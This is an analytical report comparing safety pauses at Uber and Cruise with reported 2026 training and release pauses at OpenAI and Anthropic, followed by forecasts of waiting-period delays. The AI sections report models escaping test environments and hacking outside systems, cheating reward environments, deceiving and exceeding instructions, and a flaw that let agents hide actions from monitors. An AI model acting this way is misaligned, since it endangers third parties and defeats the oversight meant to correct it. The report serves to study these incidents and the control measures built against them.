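Uber's driverless-car unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees when one of its cars hit the pedestrian on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its operator had been looking down at a phone.

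Several of Uber's decisions had made this more likely. Engineers had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the radars interfered with each other. Uber's software would not brake hard for a crash it could no longer avoid, even to reduce the impact. In autumn 2017 Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, partly to run more cars. The unit had no safety division and no manager working only on safety.

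Uber stopped all road tests the day after the crash, a week before Arizona suspended them. It commissioned an outside review, did its own, and resumed testing on 20 December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The cars drove at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash. Each carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking was on again. A new safety department, separate from the engineers developing the cars, took over operational safety and training, and any employee could ask for tests to stop.

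In May 2019 Uber expected to need four to five years to put in place one important reform, a full safety management system, which is the kind of process for finding hazards that Boeing already had. Waiting for it would have kept Uber's cars off the road until about 2023. Restarting on a short, slow loop was a reasonable compromise because the changes most relevant to the crash were already working.

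Uber's engineers also kept working during the halt, and the software improved. In a simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact would have occurred and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and its engineers knew exactly what had happened in the crash, so this was an easy test. Even so, the improvement is the opposite of what the L-1011 estimate would suggest for a six-month halt.

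Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a smaller driverless-vehicle company, in December 2020.

### Cruise, October 2023 to December 2024

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

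Cruise met the California DMV the next day. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its meetings with officials, but that connection problems had probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees knew about it. Quinn Emanuel said the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead officials at these meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

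The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the car's behavior and the failure to disclose it. Within days Cruise grounded its whole driverless fleet to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). The company later stopped supervised and manual driving too.

Cruise addressed the technical fault within weeks, updating the software and filing a recall in November, but regaining trust took much longer. In January 2024 the company published the law firm's findings, and General Motors hoped that admitting the failings would help get the cars back on the road, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). That spring Cruise resumed some driving in Phoenix, first with people at the wheel and then with safety drivers supervising the software, but it never restarted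 its driverless service.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false record to influence their investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Its written report on the crash had left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deal that let it avoid prosecution, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Less than a month later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis and moved Cruise's engineers to work on driving systems for private cars.

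### What ended the two programs?

Uber probably sold its self-driving unit because of its finances. The unit raised $1 billion from SoftBank, Toyota and Denso in 2019, after the restart, so the pause had not driven investors away. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reports that the unit was spending roughly $500 million a year and expected to run out of money by the end of 2021. Some of Uber's investors had been pressing for a change of strategy for months. The pandemic had also cut demand for rides (Transport Topics, *Aurora to Buy Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicles Arm*, 2020).

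The unit had about 1,200 employees when Uber sold it, more than the NTSB's figure for the time of the crash, so it had at least replaced the people it lost. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) cites a value of $4 billion at the sale, down from $7.25 billion the year before. The crash may have contributed to that fall, and Mathews argues that Uber never regained trust after the crash. But the $7.25 billion valuation came after both the crash and the pause.

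The causes are harder to separate at Cruise. GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Those reasons are believable, since Cruise cost $1.3 billion in 2024 while bringing in little revenue, and GM had spent more than $10 billion on it in total. Ford and Volkswagen had also given up on robotaxis, apparently without a suspension like Cruise's. But the pause made the finances worse, because Cruise spent more than a year paying for a service it couldn't sell while Waymo expanded into new cities.

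Cruise's conduct probably turned a short suspension into a long one. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything, because the car's behavior was dangerous. But after the November software update, an honest company would have had a much better case for an early return. The long suspension then probably made an already doubtful investment look hopeless.

An institution can close a program without losing control of it. General Motors, which owned about 90 percent of Cruise, chose to stop funding it. Cruise's managers lost control of the restart, first to the DMV and then to General Motors, but the DMV kept its control throughout.

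### When stopping preserves control

Pausing a program can also be the only way for an institution to keep it. Uber's records suggest that the operator in Tempe was not unusual. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although supervisors checked the videos only occasionally. With one person in each car and the backup brakes switched off, another distracted operator could have caused a second death. Nobody can show that the pause prevented one, but Uber would very likely have lost its permission to test in other states if it had happened.

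The pause also helped Uber regain permission to run tests, which Pennsylvania granted in December 2018, nine months after the crash. The following year the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, used Uber's work on safety management to challenge other developers, telling them "You do not have to have the crash first", Transport Topics reported. Duke and Johns Hopkins regained permission much faster, but they already knew what their regulator wanted.

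Cruise stopped more of its driving than California required and still didn't get its driverless service back. A voluntary halt can show that a company takes a danger seriously, but it can't replace information that the company has withheld. Uber could also resume more easily because it could put operators in its cars, while Cruise's business depended on removing them.

### The five tests

| Test | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023–24 |
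|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority | Partially met: separate safety department, but no clear power to block tests | Partially met: new chief safety officer, at first an interim appointment |
| Restart condition, written and met | Partially met: reviews finished and urgent changes made, safety management system years away | Partially met: the DMV set one, but the driverless service never returned |
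| Power to stop the work again | Partially met: employees could ask for a halt | Met: the DMV can suspend permits immediately |
| Staff and money | Met: new safety staff and $1 billion from investors | Not met: layoffs, then no funding |
| Survived two years | Partially met: Uber sold the unit just before two years were up | Not met: the robotaxi program ended within 14 months |

Uber's reforms were better than its score on the last test suggests, because the unit's staff and technology moved to Aurora when Uber sold it. But the sale made it harder to tell what happened to the safety management system, which the NTSB had recommended that Uber finish. The board closed that recommendation in April 2024, more than three years after Uber agreed to sell the unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

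## What changed when AI companies paused training and releases in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work inside their data centers in 2026, so outsiders know about the pauses mostly from what the companies chose to publish, sometimes after the work had restarted. By contrast, when Uber and Cruise stopped testing, anyone could see that their cars had left the roads.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested in an isolated environment got out of it and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

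OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time. Some restarted under new controls, while others needed changes first.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed another pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause but described it in the past tense, whereas ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the company "would pause" some training, as if the pause were about to begin.

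OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold because it first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. Many jobs involving Astra, the model with possibly critical cyber capabilities, also remained paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company's own risk framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Each paused Astra job could restart once OpenAI had moved it to a more secure environment, and the company moved safety and alignment jobs first.

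Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI needed the smaller runs to find out whether its safeguards worked, much as the FAA needed test flights to end the 737 MAX grounding.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

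The clearest change by 18 August was in monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run that used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol models. Detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

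OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. This large, continuing expense is better evidence of commitment than two weeks of delay.

OpenAI's security changes were less complete. It said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements for isolating risky jobs from the internet and from one another. It restarted reinforcement learning on some of its most capable models before it had finished securing its research systems, but kept the jobs it considered most dangerous on hold.

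### The September pause

About a month later, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The incident was an unplanned test of the summer's work, in which the barriers failed but the monitoring worked. OpenAI hasn't said whether the older or newer monitors raised the alarm, so the detection can't be credited entirely to the summer pause. Still, noticing a model's escape and stopping work within OpenAI's own systems is a clear improvement on July.

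The public learned about the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The two announcements appeared to be connected, but in October OpenAI attributed the pause to the configuration error.

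OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a weak restart condition, because only OpenAI can say whether it is confident. The steps it took were more demanding. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the exercise evidently found real weaknesses. OpenAI also barred internet access during training.

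OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) did not report the company's disclosure of this until 23 October. On 22 October, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

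OpenAI also cancelled a release planned for October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model did badly on alignment tests and was more likely than earlier models to deceive people and to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

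This decision is stronger evidence of restraint than either training pause, since OpenAI gave up the revenue from a nearly finished product. But it soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by late November. Jackson thought OpenAI deserved credit, but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

### What changed during the pauses and what came later

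On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at three stages: research, use by employees, and release to the public. According to EconoTimes, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access. If one gets online anyway, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. In August, OpenAI had relied on staff to order a pause after a serious alert.

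A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The most capable research models also stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable. This is a good design, because a fault in the oversight system stops the work instead of leaving it unsupervised.

| Change at OpenAI | When |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all training and tests with tools, for the more capable models | Required by 18 August |
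| Stronger isolation of research jobs | Begun by 18 August, unfinished when the summer pause ended |
| Break-out tests by AI agents, with fixes for the flaws they found | Before training resumed on 1 October |
| No live internet access during training | Before training resumed on 1 October |
| Safety reviews between stages, automatic pauses, Control Room | Described on 18 November, start dates unclear |
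| Outside assessors working at OpenAI | Agreed in November, after both pauses |
| New version of the risk framework | Promised in August, no known publication |

The last item matters because OpenAI's risk framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets the thresholds at which the company must add safeguards or slow down. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It had good reason to, since the July incident happened during testing and OpenAI wanted a framework that brings together safeguards for training and deployment. But the company is rewriting the rules just as its models reach their highest risk level. By mid-November it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to a separate EconoTimes report. Outsiders will need to compare the two versions to see whether the requirements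 for such a model have become stricter or looser.

The pauses probably helped with the technical changes. Research teams could restart many of their jobs only by meeting the new security requirements, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. It would also have been risky to keep the most capable models running while testing the barriers meant to contain them. Many of the changes would probably have happened anyway after July, but more slowly.

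### The assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has nearly the same access to an AI company as its employees. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that will examine different parts of the company's safety work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

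The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are the easiest to assess because it published them in detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behavior such as deception. Transluce's staff will work on site and can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

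OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce can say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release.

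However, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because OpenAI's pauses were mostly about models it had not released. One of the two models in the July incident was unreleased, and the September incident involved a research model. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, it could tell only OpenAI and the committee.

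Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work.

Neither arrangement matches what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.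 This could discourage the employees with the most serious concerns, who would probably want to speak privately.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the program as fulfilling the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in late September, which were weaker than Altman's pledge.

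The training pauses don't seem to have produced these agreements. Altman made his promise before the September pause, when Anthropic had already made a similar promise and the July incident was still causing alarm.

On 18 November, California's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped test environments, EconoTimes reported. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to adopt safeguards, which may give the company an overseer with more power than its assessors have.

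### Anthropic's earlier halts

Anthropic had paused several kinds of work before its November 2026 announcement. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes two halts that began in April, before any of the summer's incidents.

For about a month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks it uses to train models. Some environments let a model earn rewards by cheating, and the company was creating new environments faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze, it rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could return, much as each unreviewed study at Johns Hopkins needed a board's approval before it restarted.

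Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict written criteria before going back to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 faulty environments to see whether they mattered. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This suggests that the freeze addressed a real cause of dangerous behavior, though Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself and tested only its own models.

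Anthropic later admitted that its April security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests in an outside company's environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's tests. The FAA had left a similar gap in its oversight of the 737 MAX, when it inspected finished aircraft closely but missed faulty work earlier in production.

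Anthropic then paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, including tests run by outsiders. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During these pauses, it built monitors that can block a dangerous action, end the task and alert a person. By 31 August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or an improved monitor.

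In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios. The later disclosure is consistent with that statement, because pausing some training environments is much narrower than pausing the models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that "neither is stopping," although both companies had slowed parts of their work.

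### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable models.

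Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas nearly every other pause described so far followed an accident, a security failure or a failed inspection.

Smaller-scale research continues, and models already on sale stay available. A pause on "general" release also appears to allow both companies to give new models to selected partners, as they had already done.

Anthropic decides when to restart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral" and says the company hopes to formalize them over time. He presents them as early steps towards principles he wants Congress to write into law.

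The two pauses end in different ways. Pretraining can restart in January whether or not security has improved, although "at least" lets Anthropic wait longer. The release pause depends on better filters, which is closer to a real safety condition. But there is no known public standard for how good the filters must be, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether Anthropic has met the condition. The exit criteria Anthropic gave its engineering teams in April would be a useful model for public criteria on restarting pretraining in January.

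### A commitment removed in February

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, the company removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. A Next Web timeline of the company's year describes this as Anthropic weakening its own safety pledge.

Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it could not build AI safely. But he considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. He favors slowing down instead.

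This position is coherent, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful competitors. The November delay is also consistent with it. But the February change replaced a written rule with the judgment of the company's leaders, which they can revise at any time. Although they slowed down in November, they could later decide to speed up if a competitor pulls ahead.

Amodei's main argument for staying at the frontier is that other companies copy good practices when they see a leading company adopt them. The example of embedded evaluators partly supports this, because OpenAI promised them the same access after Anthropic did, but then agreed to something weaker.

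### METR's view from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, has the strongest access of any outside assessor at either company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. (Bank examiners also have a regulator behind them that can order changes, which METR does not.)

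Five days later METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

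This is probably the most useful evidence about Anthropic's pause. If limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, the risk will grow as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. Delaying the training of a more capable model then makes sense, but only if Anthropic uses the delay to fix the weaknesses METR found.

The review also shows why access matters, because METR reached a less favorable view of the monitoring after seeing material unavailable to the public. But in a November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic argued that publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to rely on METR's judgment.

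Other critics objected to more than Anthropic's safeguards. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the commitments dropped in February. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The criticism may have influenced him, but he had been arguing for a slower pace since early autumn, and Anthropic could not easily have planned such a large change in less than two weeks.

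### The five tests

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority | Partially met: a board committee receives assessors' full findings, but its role in the restarts is unclear | Partially met: executives decide, and METR can only report |
| Restart condition, written and met | Partially met: barriers tested and fixed, but the stated condition was only confidence | Partially met: clear criteria in April, too early for the November pauses |
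| Power to stop the work again | Met: paused again in September, then added automatic stops | Met: monitors can end a task, and the company delayed work again in November |
| Staff and money | Partially met: expensive monitoring, but short assessor projects | Partially met: more than 100 staff moved, for an unknown period |
| Survived two years | Too early | Too early |

Both companies pass the third test because they can stop their own work, as the Army could when it paused Apache training. No outside assessor at either company can order a stop, whereas the FAA could ground the MAX against Boeing's wishes. A company's ability to stop its own work is most useful when its leaders want to stop.

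The fifth test can't be applied until the second half of 2028, and passing it would not guarantee much. Anthropic's 2023 commitments to pause lasted more than two years, but the company removed them a few months before the summer's incidents.

### Restraint, or delay on the companies' own terms?

There is good evidence that some of the restraint is real. OpenAI gave up a planned release and accepted a large, continuing cost for monitoring. Anthropic delayed its next model even though no accident had forced it to and it had no assurance that competitors would wait. If the companies only wanted good publicity, they could have gotten it with smaller sacrifices.

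The companies also set almost all the terms, including what to stop and when to restart. They disclosed several of the halts only afterwards, and most commercial work continued. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing.

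More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter during the summer asking the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The two companies' leaders evidently don't think voluntary pauses by individual companies are enough.

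The evidence suggests that OpenAI made real but incomplete improvements. Its monitors detected the September incident, and it tested its barriers before restarting, but nobody outside the company is known to have confirmed that the barriers now work. The assessors who arrived later could help check them if OpenAI gives them enough access.

Anthropic's pause is harder to judge because it hasn't ended. Six weeks may be enough for some security work, so restarting in January would not by itself show that the pause accomplished nothing. The pause would be more convincing if Anthropic published what it had fixed and METR, which already has staff inside the company, confirmed the fixes before pretraining began.

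## How much time would a short pause in frontier AI buy?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while much of its other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks AI companies should stop for much longer.

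A six-week pause would delay dangerous capabilities by about two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the pause's length. Lifland thinks the group's forecasting model slightly understates the delay, but even a delay twice as long would be less than a week.

### Where the six weeks go

Pretraining is only one of the ways Anthropic improves its models. During the delay, its researchers can still test ideas in smaller training runs, improve current models through reinforcement learning, and use those models to write code and plan experiments. They may also be able to use some of the chips set aside for the delayed run. They can apply what they learn when pretraining starts, so the resulting model should be somewhat better than if they had started six weeks earlier.

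The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. Lifland's estimate amounts to research going about 6 percent slower during that time. This is believable if the new model would be only slightly more useful to researchers than current ones, but too low if it would be a large improvement.

Other proposals to restrict pretraining have the same weakness. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested that companies agree to limit how well their pretrained models predict text until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behavior. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged such a limit would miss advances made outside pretraining.

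### How a waiting period works

A waiting period lets a company train a new model but stops it from using that model to build better ones for a fixed time. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days at first and lets a government agency extend it. The aim is to keep AI models from building their own successors faster than people can follow. A detailed version comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*:

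1. A company trains a model that is substantially more capable than the last one to complete a wait.
2. It sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of that exact version, which starts the clock.
3. During the wait, staff may test the new version for safety and continue training it, but they do their other work with older models.
4. When the wait ends, they may use the new version for research.
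5. The next version starts a new wait.

The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow an exception, such as using a repaired model against another model that is already causing damage.

Anthropic's 14-day trial is simpler. It covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the company's commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Safety research can apparently use the new model at once, so someone has to decide which research counts as safety. This will be difficult because most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

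A short wait before researchers use each new model can delay progress more than one longer halt, because the wait recurs with every model. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the one before. In 14 days with the old model, they do work that would take 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait loses them 2.3 days. Over six models, they lose 14 days. If each new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven days per model, or 42 days over six. The wait therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and more as AI takes over the work.

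Häggström, a critic of the plan, made a simpler calculation. He supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before it could no longer stop its AI, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. He called even this too little, and said the estimate was generous because it assumes no progress during the waits. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model.

### The forecasts

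Lifland estimated how waiting periods would affect two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly everything.

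| Wait for each new model | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay grows with each milestone because more models have had to wait by then. The first milestone may also come too soon for a longer wait to add much delay. In the 60-to-90-day case, Lifland assumed that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. The 14-day figures also assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. If the company applied the wait only to major new models, the delay would probably be shorter.

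The two sets of figures are fairly consistent, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Gould and Bostock attribute their result to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They also point out that four months is much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. A limit on research computing might come closer to that. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap would buy a year.

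These estimates also assume that the company waiting is the one that would otherwise reach the milestone first. If another company were about to reach it, Anthropic's wait would delay only Anthropic.

### How the forecasting model works

In the AI Futures Project's model, people and AI systems think of ideas, write code and run experiments on a company's chips. The ideas that work produce more capable AI, which then does more of the next round of research. Progress speeds up if AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and otherwise levels off.

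The results depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up research, and on how quickly its "research taste" improves, meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run. They also depend on how far a shortage of chips holds researchers back. A simple formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows why chips matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it in this form:

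software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labor here includes work by people and by AI. Doubling labor alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, because the extra ideas have to share the same chips. Doubling both labor and chips makes it twice as fast. A waiting period temporarily reduces the quality of AI labor, so it slows progress more if labor is the limiting factor.

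### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

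The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included other developers' models, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

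METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But METR reported that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) This is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because in Greenblatt's formula, with computing held fixed, labor would have to increase by a factor of 2.6 to produce it.

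The finding surprised the forecasters, who less than three months earlier had put the chance of so large an effect by November at under 4 percent, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

If METR is right, waiting periods matter more than they would have a year ago. At the current speed-up, a company that went 14 days without any AI would lose about six days of progress. It would lose less if only its newest model were off limits, but the loss should grow as AI does more of the research. AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for a stricter rule that would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. The rule would slow progress most if AI was improving itself quickly, so people who doubt this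 will happen have less reason to oppose it.

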